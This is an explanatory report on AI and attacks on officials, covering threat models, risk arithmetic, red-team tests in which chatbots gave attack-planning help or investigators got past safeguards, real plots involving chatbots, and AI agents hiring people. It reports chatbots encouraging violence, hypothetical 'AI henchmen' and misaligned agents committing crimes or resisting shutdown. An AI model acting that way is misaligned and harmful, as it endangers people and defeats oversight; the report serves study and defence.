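# AI systems and the assassination, blackmail and bribery of officials: threat models, evidence and safeguards

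## The threat and the steps it involves

People have long used assassination, blackmail and bribery to remove public officials or control what they do. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, ask whether AI makes these crimes easier to commit and whether an AI system might one day commit them for its own ends. Answering these questions requires a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, with what capabilities, and what would stop them.

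An early statement of the concern is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report published in February 2018 by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI. The report argues from general properties of the technology. If software does a task more cheaply than a person, and anyone can copy the software, then more people can carry out a familiar attack, more often, and against targets that were previously not worth the effort. The report also argues that autonomous weapons increase psychological distance, because someone who kills with one instead of a handgun need not be at the scene or look at the victim. Military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, often develop post-traumatic stress. People who don't have to watch may be less reluctant to kill.

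One scenario in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a fictional police document about a finance minister in Berlin who is killed by a booby-trapped cleaning robot. The paper mentions bribery in only half a line, as "(malicious) offers" to influential people. It presents its scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and it identified no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack at the time, let alone an assassination. It covers only harm that a person or organisation intends, which excludes an AI system acting on its own goals.

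### Three acts, three kinds of principal

Assassination here means the deliberate killing of a public official for reasons connected with the office. Blackmail means coercing an official by threatening harm, most often the release of damaging information. A threat of violence works in much the same way, and lawyers tend to classify both as extortion. Bribery means giving or offering an official something of value in return for how they use the office. Legal definitions vary by country, but the differences have little effect on the steps involved.

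Assassination differs from bribery and blackmail in what the target has to know. The victim of an assassination need not know anything beforehand, but bribery and blackmail work by influencing an official's decisions, so the official has to know, and every approach creates a witness. A killing removes the official, but the killer usually does not choose the successor. Bribery and blackmail leave the official in place with all their powers, which is more useful to anyone who wants particular decisions, but the official has to keep complying.

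The principal is the person, group, state or AI system whose goal the operation serves, and there are three kinds to keep apart.

The most familiar threat is a person with no special access who misuses a model. They might use a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. *Law-Following AI*, a paper by four legal scholars (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which a criminal gang tells an AI system to find people who have just made money in cryptocurrency and extort them. The system picks a 16-year-old. The example doesn't involve an official, but a gang that wanted a planning decision instead of money could give much the same instruction.

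A state, or an insider with privileged access, can control how the government sets up a model, and so has no need to trick the model or remove its safeguards. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI systems to assassinate the rival candidate. Human officers might refuse such an order, but AI systems built only for loyalty, which the scholars call "AI henchmen", might not. The same concern recurs in research on AI-enabled coups.

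The remaining possibility is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that neither its developers nor its users intended, and an official could obstruct or advance those goals. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, also separates this from misuse. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the report puts malicious use in one category and malfunctions, including a possible loss of control, in another. The distinction matters because refusing criminals' requests is a good safeguard against criminals but doesn't help when a system acts without anyone's request.

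### What an AI agent is, and what it lacks

A chatbot that only answers questions can advise a principal, but an AI agent can also do some of the work, because it can use tools over many steps, for example to send messages or make payments. The definition of an AI agent in the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* stresses complex goals, independent planning and direct action in virtual or real environments. O'Keefe and colleagues reserve the term for a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and no such system existed when they wrote in 2025.

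Evidence that an AI agent can do each step of a long task does not establish that it can reliably complete the whole task. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* reports that, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, AI could help at several points in a cyberattack but could not "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Agents lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple mistakes. Those findings date from February 2026, and agents have since become better at long tasks, so it would be unwise to count on the weakness lasting.

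An agent also lacks four things that a human conspirator has.

An AI agent has no body. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their argument to work at a computer because robotics has advanced more slowly. To do anything physical, an agent needs a machine it can control or an intermediary, a person who is paid, persuaded or deceived into carrying out part of an operation.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or hold a bank account in its own name. Existing law directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates a company. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons with rights.

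An AI system also has no money of its own, though it may control someone else's. Its lack of money is a weaker barrier than its lack of a body, since many legitimate uses of agents involve giving them money to spend.

An AI agent is also hard to punish, because a prison sentence is no threat to software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible substitutes, such as disabling an agent, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it, but says that each is hard to design. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains part of the difficulty. Switching an agent off may be expensive for a business that depends on it. Developers could try to build agents that value money or freedom, so that they have something to lose, but valuing its own funds would give an agent a conflict of interest with its user, and valuing its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

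If an AI agent has a human principal, that person can still go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this would give even an AI henchman reason to avoid crimes that investigators could easily trace to its principal. But prosecutors often break a criminal group by offering one member a lighter sentence for testifying against the others, and that offer wouldn't work on an AI agent. An agent that runs on a company's servers does carry a risk that few human accomplices do, because the company can monitor what its customers do.

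### Six steps

Any of the three acts, whoever the principal is, involves roughly the same steps.

| Step | In an assassination | In blackmail or bribery | AI capability it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Which official, and what the death should bring about | Which decision, and which official controls it | Planning, and keeping to one aim through a long task |
| Information | Facts about the official's role and life | Interests, needs or secrets that could give leverage | Searching and combining large amounts of text |
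| People or means | A willing person, or a machine | Often nobody except the official | Persuasion, or control of a machine |
| Payment or threat | A reward for any intermediary | The bribe or the threat itself | Access to money; believable communication |
| Execution | The killing | The official does what the principal wants | Physical action for a killing; lasting influence over a person for the rest |
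| Staying undiscovered | Nobody reports the plan or traces it back | The same, for as long as the official is useful | Very few errors, and good judgement about people |

In the table, leverage means information about someone, or power over them, that makes a threat against them effective. Current AI systems are strongest in the first two rows, where the work consists of reading, reasoning and writing. Persuasion also uses language, but it depends on how another person responds. The steps in the last two rows depend on the physical world or on people who may change their minds.

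### A simple probability model

Risk analysts in other industries multiply probabilities along a chain like this one, and several researchers have applied this method to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split a risk into the number of actors who might try, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the harm if it does. They developed the method on cyberattacks. Nobody has published such estimates for attacks on officials, so **every probability below is illustrative** and is meant only to show how the parts of the problem fit together.

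If an operation has *k* steps, all of them necessary, and step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* independently of the others, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole operation has only about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). If an AI system raised the chance of success to 95% for the two planning steps, the goal and the information, the operation's chance would rise to about 22% (0.95² × 0.7⁴).

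That is nearly double, which should concern anyone responsible for an official's safety. Further help with planning could add little in this example, because even with flawless planning, the chance of completing the other four steps is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If one step has a probability of only 0.1, the whole operation cannot do better than 10%. The value of uplift (how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available) therefore depends on which step it improves. Doubling the weakest step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total, while improving a step that already stands at 0.95 can raise the total by at most about 5%. Murray and colleagues recommend looking for such bottlenecks when deciding which safeguards to fund.

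The choice of six steps is somewhat arbitrary. Adding a seventh at 0.7 would lower the first result from 12% to 8%, even though the threat itself had not changed. Murray and colleagues point out that the more finely an analyst divides a scenario, the more the estimate describes one particular route, and real offenders may find another. They may also retry a failed step. A step with a 10% chance per try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so the 10% cap holds only for an operation that gets a single try at its weakest step.

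Trying again has a price where the step involves people. Say that a principal approaches ten people, and each has a 15% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

or about 80%. Put the two figures together, with each person having a 10% chance of agreeing, a 15% chance of reporting and a 75% chance of doing neither. If the principal approaches all ten, somebody agrees and nobody reports in only about 14% of cases. An AI agent can write to ten people as easily as to one, but that does nothing to make the ten keep quiet. An agent with no body has to rely on other people for physical work, so this term weighs heavily on it.

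### The argument from scale, and where independence fails

There is a reply to all this, and it is the best reason for taking low probabilities seriously. Suppose that an attempt has only a 2% chance of success, and that 100 attempts take place independently of one another. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. This is the 2018 report's point about more actors and more frequent attacks, in numerical form. AI does not have to make any single attacker formidable. It may be enough that many more people try.

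The argument is much stronger for a hundred unconnected people than for one principal making a hundred attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of leading investigators back to a common source, the chance that at least one of a hundred does so is above 99%. The 87% may apply to society as a whole, but a single principal who wants to remain hidden, whether a state, an insider or a misaligned system, also faces that chance of being traced.

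Both calculations assume independence, which is seldom true, and the error can go either way.

An attacker who is good at one step of an operation tends to be good at the others, so multiplying the average success rates for each step can understate the chance of completing the operation. If half of all attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45, the average per step is 0.7, but the average chance of completing six steps is about 37%, roughly three times what multiplying the averages gives. A single AI model that helped with every step would be a common cause of success across them. Steps can also work against each other. Approaching more people raises both the chance that one of them agrees and the chance that the plan is exposed, and in that case multiplying the averages overstates the chance of success.

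The multiplication is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Multiplying success rates from six unrelated experiments would be a mistake. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional estimates, and their method allows for a shared factor, such as attacker skill, that affects several steps. The companion study on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), conditions the estimates on AI benchmark scores, which accounts for some of the correlation between steps.

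The argument from scale is weaker if attempts face a shared obstacle. An average success rate of 2% could mean that each attempt has an independent 2% chance, which makes the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts 87%. It could also mean that a common barrier, such as a model's refusals or a protection service's routine checks, has a one-in-ten chance of being down, and that each attempt has a 20% chance if it is down and no chance otherwise. The probability of at least one success is then only about 10%. A failed attempt may also alert the protectors, but a successful one may attract imitators, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not yet link the number of people who try to the chance of success.

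### Three grades of evidence

Replacing the illustrative numbers with real ones requires evidence, and evidence about misuse varies in strength. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, sorts it into three grades: plausibility, performance and observed use.

A malicious use is plausible if a system could serve that purpose even once. Testers usually assess this by red-teaming, in which they act as hostile users and try to draw out harmful behaviour. They can do this quickly, and before a company releases the system. But a success may be a fluke, and testers may fail only because they did not find the right instructions or tools. Goldstein and Sastry call this second difficulty the capability elicitation problem and see no complete solution to it.

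Performance is how well the system serves the purpose, and above all whether it does so better than what a bad actor already has. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, controlled experiments and cost estimates. Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. As a cautionary example, Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear results.

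Researchers can test how well a model gathers information or persuades a volunteer, but they cannot ethically run a trial of an assassination or give a new system to real extortionists. Performance tests will therefore produce more evidence about the early steps of an operation, but little about its execution, where analysts will have to rely on research into past crimes. A strong result on information-gathering covers only one of the factors that are multiplied together to estimate the overall threat.

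Observed use is evidence of whether people do it in practice, and if so who, how often and in what form. It comes from AI companies' monitoring of their users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. No other grade of evidence shows directly what real offenders choose to do, which analysts have often guessed wrong. In the 1980s, for example, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their own activities. The weakness of observed use is that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones. The likelihood of detection also varies among the three acts. The killing of an official seldom escapes notice, though an AI system's part in it might. Both parties to a successful bribe have reason to keep quiet, so a lack of known cases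 is weaker evidence that bribery isn't happening than that assassination isn't.

Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people misusing AI and only briefly about systems that act by themselves, but the grades can also be applied to misalignment with some adjustment. Plausibility becomes whether a system has ever done such a thing unasked in a test, performance becomes how often and under what conditions it does so, and observed use becomes whether it has happened outside a test. Researchers estimating the risk of misuse can compare a crime committed with AI to the historical rate of the same crime without it, but Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline.

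## What chatbots have given people planning attacks

A chatbot can give someone planning an attack information that they could not have found or understood on their own. It can also save them time by collecting in an afternoon what would have taken them weeks. And it can encourage them, even without giving them any information. People who disagree about whether chatbots help attackers often have different kinds of help in mind.

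Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, because anyone can want to kill a crowd but doing it takes specialised knowledge. That is plausible for bombs, but less plausible for killing one official, which an attacker can attempt with an ordinary weapon. If so, new information should add less to an assassination than to a bombing, and encouragement should add relatively more. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on information for attacks on crowds, rather than on encouragement to kill an official.

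### The test that included politicians

The main exception is a study that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published with the broadcaster CNN in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* (2026) reports that CCDH researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and questioned ten popular chatbots, eight of which were willing to help. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and the assassination of politicians. Each chatbot gave four responses per scenario, and about three-quarters of the 720 responses contained what CCDH counted as actionable help.

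Results varied widely between products. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases (68%), according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* (2026). Differences this wide suggest that refusal depends heavily on how much a company has worked on it. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, similarly told CNN that the companies would know about these concerns but had not necessarily invested in protections, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). In response to the study, Meta and Microsoft said they had since made fixes.

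Two of the exchanges that reached the press concerned politicians. In one, a user asked DeepSeek for examples of political assassinations and the address of a politician's office. When he then asked about choosing a firearm, the reply included "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Mediafax's *Experții avertizează* (2026). In the other, Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, suggested that the user beat up the US senator Chuck Schumer. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) counts this among seven cases in which Character.AI actively encouraged violence. The reported rates are all per chatbot, so there is no separate figure for assassination.

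Some of the help consisted of facts that anyone can look up, such as an office address. Asking for an office address is innocent by itself, but the order of a user's questions should raise concern. Claude refused one request by pointing to the pattern of the earlier ones. The study is therefore good evidence about whether chatbots recognise that a user is planning violence and respond accordingly, but weak evidence that they gave a would-be assassin information he couldn't have found elsewhere.

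### A benchmark for terrorism

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, announced the results of a larger test it had run. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) introduces the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (CT-AI), which covered 27 models. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by the organisation's director, explains that each request was a single question and that the testers did not follow up or try again after a refusal. Graders sorted nearly 2,500 responses, though some accounts put the number a little above 2,300.

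The models refused outright in 57% of cases. About a third of responses (32% according to DW) contained usable help. In 15% of cases, the response opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway, which Hadley calls hedged compliance. A company that checked only for a refusal or warning would count these responses as successes.

Hadley describes every figure as a lower bound, because real users persist after a refusal. He is right about persistence, but the choice of models inflates the figures. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards third parties had removed. Most people use one of a few large commercial chatbots, and those did better than average. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* (2026) gives scores out of 100 of 98 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok. These scores aren't directly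 comparable, because the testers used a more advanced, paid version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting for the others. The figure of one-third is an average over this list of models and doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary user of an ordinary chatbot gets help.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several simpler weapons, which are more relevant to an attack on one person. Compliance also varied with the user's stated purpose, from 17% to 42% for requests with identical technical content. Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

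In the autumn of 2026 the organisation published a second edition, with 627 questions and 162 models, of which it ranked 134. Only two passed, both of them Anthropic's, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* (2026). The other 132 all gave something useful to an attacker, as UA.News' *Test finds dangerous responses in 132 of 134 AI models* (2026) reports. This sounds far worse than July, but much of the difference comes from counting models instead of responses. Suppose that a model slips on only one question in 200, independently each time. The chance that it slips at least once in 627 questions is

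1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶²⁷ ≈ 0.96

or 96%. Counted by response, the second edition looks milder. Users who declared a terrorist purpose got a usable answer in fewer than 2% of cases, and users who described themselves differently got one in 16.9%. Both numbers are well below July's, although the models and questions changed between the editions, so they don't show that chatbots have improved. Which count matters depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one particular answer from one chatbot faces the rate per response, while someone prepared to try dozens of models can look for the weakest.

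Models without safeguards are a separate problem. In July the two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and in the second edition all 13 models of this kind failed. One of Meta's open-weight models scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The refusal rates of commercial chatbots are irrelevant to anyone who has such a model. But a model that complies does not always give a correct answer. Hadley notes that removing the safeguards can damage a model's performance, and the second edition measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

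### Four plans in under twelve hours

The most realistic test came from investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. They wanted a complete plan and had time to persist. GAO ran the test covertly in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one test each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to each of two scenarios that did not involve an official, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

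The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed material or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO has withheld the prompts and methods. It checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and called them "largely viable". In an interview described in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

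IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one response proposed a date that did not match any scheduled event, and that others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Experienced investigators who visit the site will catch mistakes like these, but a novice who trusts the chatbot may not. The mistakes would probably do more damage to a plan against an official than to one against a substation, because officials move around.

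OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO answered that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI, and that ChatGPT had in the end provided information usable in an attack. Both statements can be true, but the test is poor evidence of what an amateur would have ended up with, because the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own professional experience.

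OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this. Even if it is accurate, replaying a fixed set of requests is an easier test than the original, because GAO's investigators reacted to each refusal as they met it and would have reacted to Astra's too. The rerun shows some progress on the old requests, but not how long a determined person would need to get the same material from Astra.

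Anthropic raised the most important objection, asking whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's public summary, which says that the information was not new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours come from GAO's tests, but the weeks and months are an estimate, which GAO did not test, of how long the work would otherwise take.

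### What a controlled study would measure

To settle Anthropic's question, researchers would have to run something like a drug trial. They would recruit people with similar skills and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups would get the same task, the same time limit and the same access to the internet, but only one would have the AI system. Graders who did not know which group a participant belonged to would then judge the results. The uplift is

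P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

and the study would record the difference in time taken as well. Subtraction is the whole point of the exercise. If 60% of people with a chatbot succeed, that is alarming if only 10% succeed without one and of little interest if 58% do.

Such a study would also need roughly 300 people in each group to tell a rise from 20% to 30% apart from chance, by the usual statistical standards. GAO ran one test per platform and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms.

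None of the three tests was a study of this kind. CCDH's test had no comparison group, and its researchers weren't trying to complete a task. GAO's investigators were trying to complete one, but nobody attempted the same task without AI. GAO randomly assigned scenarios to platforms, but that doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from the user's skill.

CT-AI comes closest on one point, because it compares the models' responses with search results. Hadley's team had an automated system run the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one response that went beyond the public material, and nine of them gave accurate, actionable detail. This is a serious answer to the claim that everything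 is already on the internet. But the study only compares texts, and a better text helps only a person who can understand it, notice its errors and carry it out. The number of models that went beyond the public material at least once is also a poor measure of how often this happens.

Sceptics say that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but replies that an open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, fits that description very well. The gain in efficiency is mostly time saved, which helps some attackers more than others. Saving a few weeks of research changes little for an organisation that prepares for a year. It could matter much more for someone acting on a grievance, since a long preparation gives him time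 to change his mind and gives other people time to notice. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, raised this concern when he said that a user can go from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed plan within minutes. So far nobody has measured whether attackers who use chatbots act sooner.

Researchers could ethically run such a study on the information-gathering step of attacks on officials by measuring how long volunteers take, with and without AI, to compile public information about someone who has agreed to take part.

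### People who used chatbots

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had listed more than 30 real incidents, including cases of terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though the connection between the AI use and the deaths isn't always clear. In November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed at least a dozen people. The engineer in the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). He may well have learned something from ChatGPT that he couldn't have learned from YouTube, but the published details don't show whether he did.

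The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots in which the planners used chatbots. It opens with the case of a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

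Counts of plots that involved AI will rise regardless of how much chatbots help attackers, because as more people use chatbots, more attackers will too, just as nearly all attackers now have a search history. To infer an effect, one would want to know whether plots have become more frequent or more competent, which these counts don't show. They also miss cases because, as Hadley points out, prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only what reached a legal charge.

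Few of the publicly reported cases have much to do with officials. The best known concern schools and universities. They include the shootings at Florida State University and at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and a stabbing that a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT to research. The closest to a plot against officials seems to be the case of a French teenager arrested in 2025. According to Mediafax, the authorities suspected the teenager of using ChatGPT to plan attacks on embassies, government institutions and schools. The reported targets were buildings rather than a named person. The scarcity of cases involving officials is not very reassuring, because if one plot in twenty targeted an official, a list of twelve plots would contain none about 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

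The most detailed account of observed use concerns an organisation rather than lone attackers. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and published her findings in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports that both of the movement's main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), were using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. Earlier analysts had thought jihadists were adopting AI slowly. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026) reports that the factions had set up dedicated AI units and used most of the major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing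 that users got around some safeguards.

These groups are more likely to have learned something new from chatbots than the student in the Montreal case. They already had weapons, money and willing members, but few experts, and they learned by dangerous experiment. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

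Still, these accounts are retrospective, and a fighter who believes a chatbot improved his work may be wrong. Juelich had studied the movement for almost a decade, and she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. Her long acquaintance with the movement makes candour more likely, but her sample was limited to people she could reach. The *Washington Examiner* dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. This matters because a chatbot in 2023 could provide much less information than one in 2026 and had different safeguards. Boko Haram was killing politicians and police officers long before chatbots were available, so AI adds to an ability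 to attack officials that the group already had.

### Encouragement and the Chail case

The clearest case of a chatbot's involvement in an attempt on a head of state predates all these tests, and the chatbot provided hardly any useful information. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he regarded as his girlfriend on Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and partners. When he told it that he was an assassin, its reply was admiring. In October 2023 a judge in London sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure psychiatric hospital.

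The chatbot alone does not explain the attempt. Chail opened his account only about three weeks beforehand. By then he had already applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police to get close to the royal family, and he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. The judge found that his homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. He got approval from the companion chatbot, whereas a friend or relative who heard the same plan might have argued with him or called the police. No court could establish whether he would have turned back without that approval.

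Hadley relies heavily on encouragement in his reply to the objection about search engines. He says the objection assumes that one decisive paragraph turns a person who can't build a device into one who can. For someone who is radicalising himself, he argues, a model may instead ease his hesitation or treat the project as serious, and small nudges add up over a long exchange. Chail's case fits this description well. But the objection was about information, not encouragement, and CT-AI can't test the effect of encouragement because it grades a single answer to a single question. CCDH's conversations were longer, at four questions each, and only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence in them.

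Chatbots can also weaken a user's resolve. In CCDH's test, Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, often by offering a crisis helpline, and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. A person who confides in such a chatbot before an attack may be better off than one who confides in nobody. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark for how chatbots behave in conversations about radicalisation to violence (Digital Public Square, *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, 2026). Such a benchmark can grade what a chatbot writes over a whole conversation, but it is much harder to study what the person does afterwards, because no researcher could ethically assign people who are considering violence to a chatbot that approves of it.

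## Acting through hired people and remote machines

Someone who plans an attack with a chatbot still carries it out in person, but an AI agent has no body and would need to act through another person or a machine. Criminals and states have used both methods to direct violence from a distance for years, and their record is better evidence than anything yet known about AI agents.

### Workers who don't know what they are part of

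Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents can already commit crimes offline by hiring people through ordinary freelance platforms. Most other writers on the subject have assumed that crime by AI systems will stay online until robots improve. To hire people, an agent needs a user's payment details and login, but with these it can find workers, write to them and pay them.

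Krook introduces the problem with three scenarios. In the first, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and hold its meetings. The user, who never intended a crime, discovers this weeks later. In the second, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they asked for or whether the agent did something else. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people who each see only a small part of it.

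English law calls someone who unknowingly commits a criminal act an innocent agent. Krook cites the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. The law holds whoever arranged the crime responsible. If an AI agent arranged it, there may be no one to hold responsible, because the law does not treat the AI as a person. Legal scholars call this a responsibility gap.

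To measure the gap, Krook works through five scenarios, adding a user who deliberately gets an agent to commit a crime and a group of users who share an agent. For each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be criminally liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the deliberate criminal, ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine noes are for the AI agent itself, which present law cannot convict in any scenario, and the worker could be liable in all five if he knew what he was doing.

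That condition matters a great deal for assassination. An agent could divide the preparations into harmless-looking errands, and the people who ran them might not know what they were for, but the person who does the killing nearly always knows. One exception is the death of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. Two women put a nerve agent on his face and later said they had thought they were filming a prank. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one and accepted a plea to a lesser offence from the other.

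So even the people who carry out a killing can be deceived about what they are doing. But the women had met their recruiters and practised the supposed prank with them, and they said the men gave them the substance at the airport. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia the same day. An AI agent that copied the deception would still need people to do what those men did, and those people would have to know its purpose.

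### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post paid tasks for people, opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which are meant for software rather than for people using the web page. People can use these channels too, so AI systems may not have decided to post all 99 tasks. Some accounts did behave like software, including one that posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

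Two coders independently read every task and sorted the abusive ones into six classes: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral bonus fraud. The median price on the site was $25 per worker. One task required workers to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them face to face. Someone could post the same request about an official, and the worker would have no way of knowing why.

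Other tasks in the count are hard to see as threats. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance tasks came from an automated system that had workers phone a public library, in at least one case to confirm its opening hours. Both coders also classed as security-relevant a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a Barcelona venue. They may have reasoned that an agent able to send a stranger to an exact place at an exact time could do so for worse purposes. That is true, but it means the count measures what the site could be used for as much as what people were using it for.

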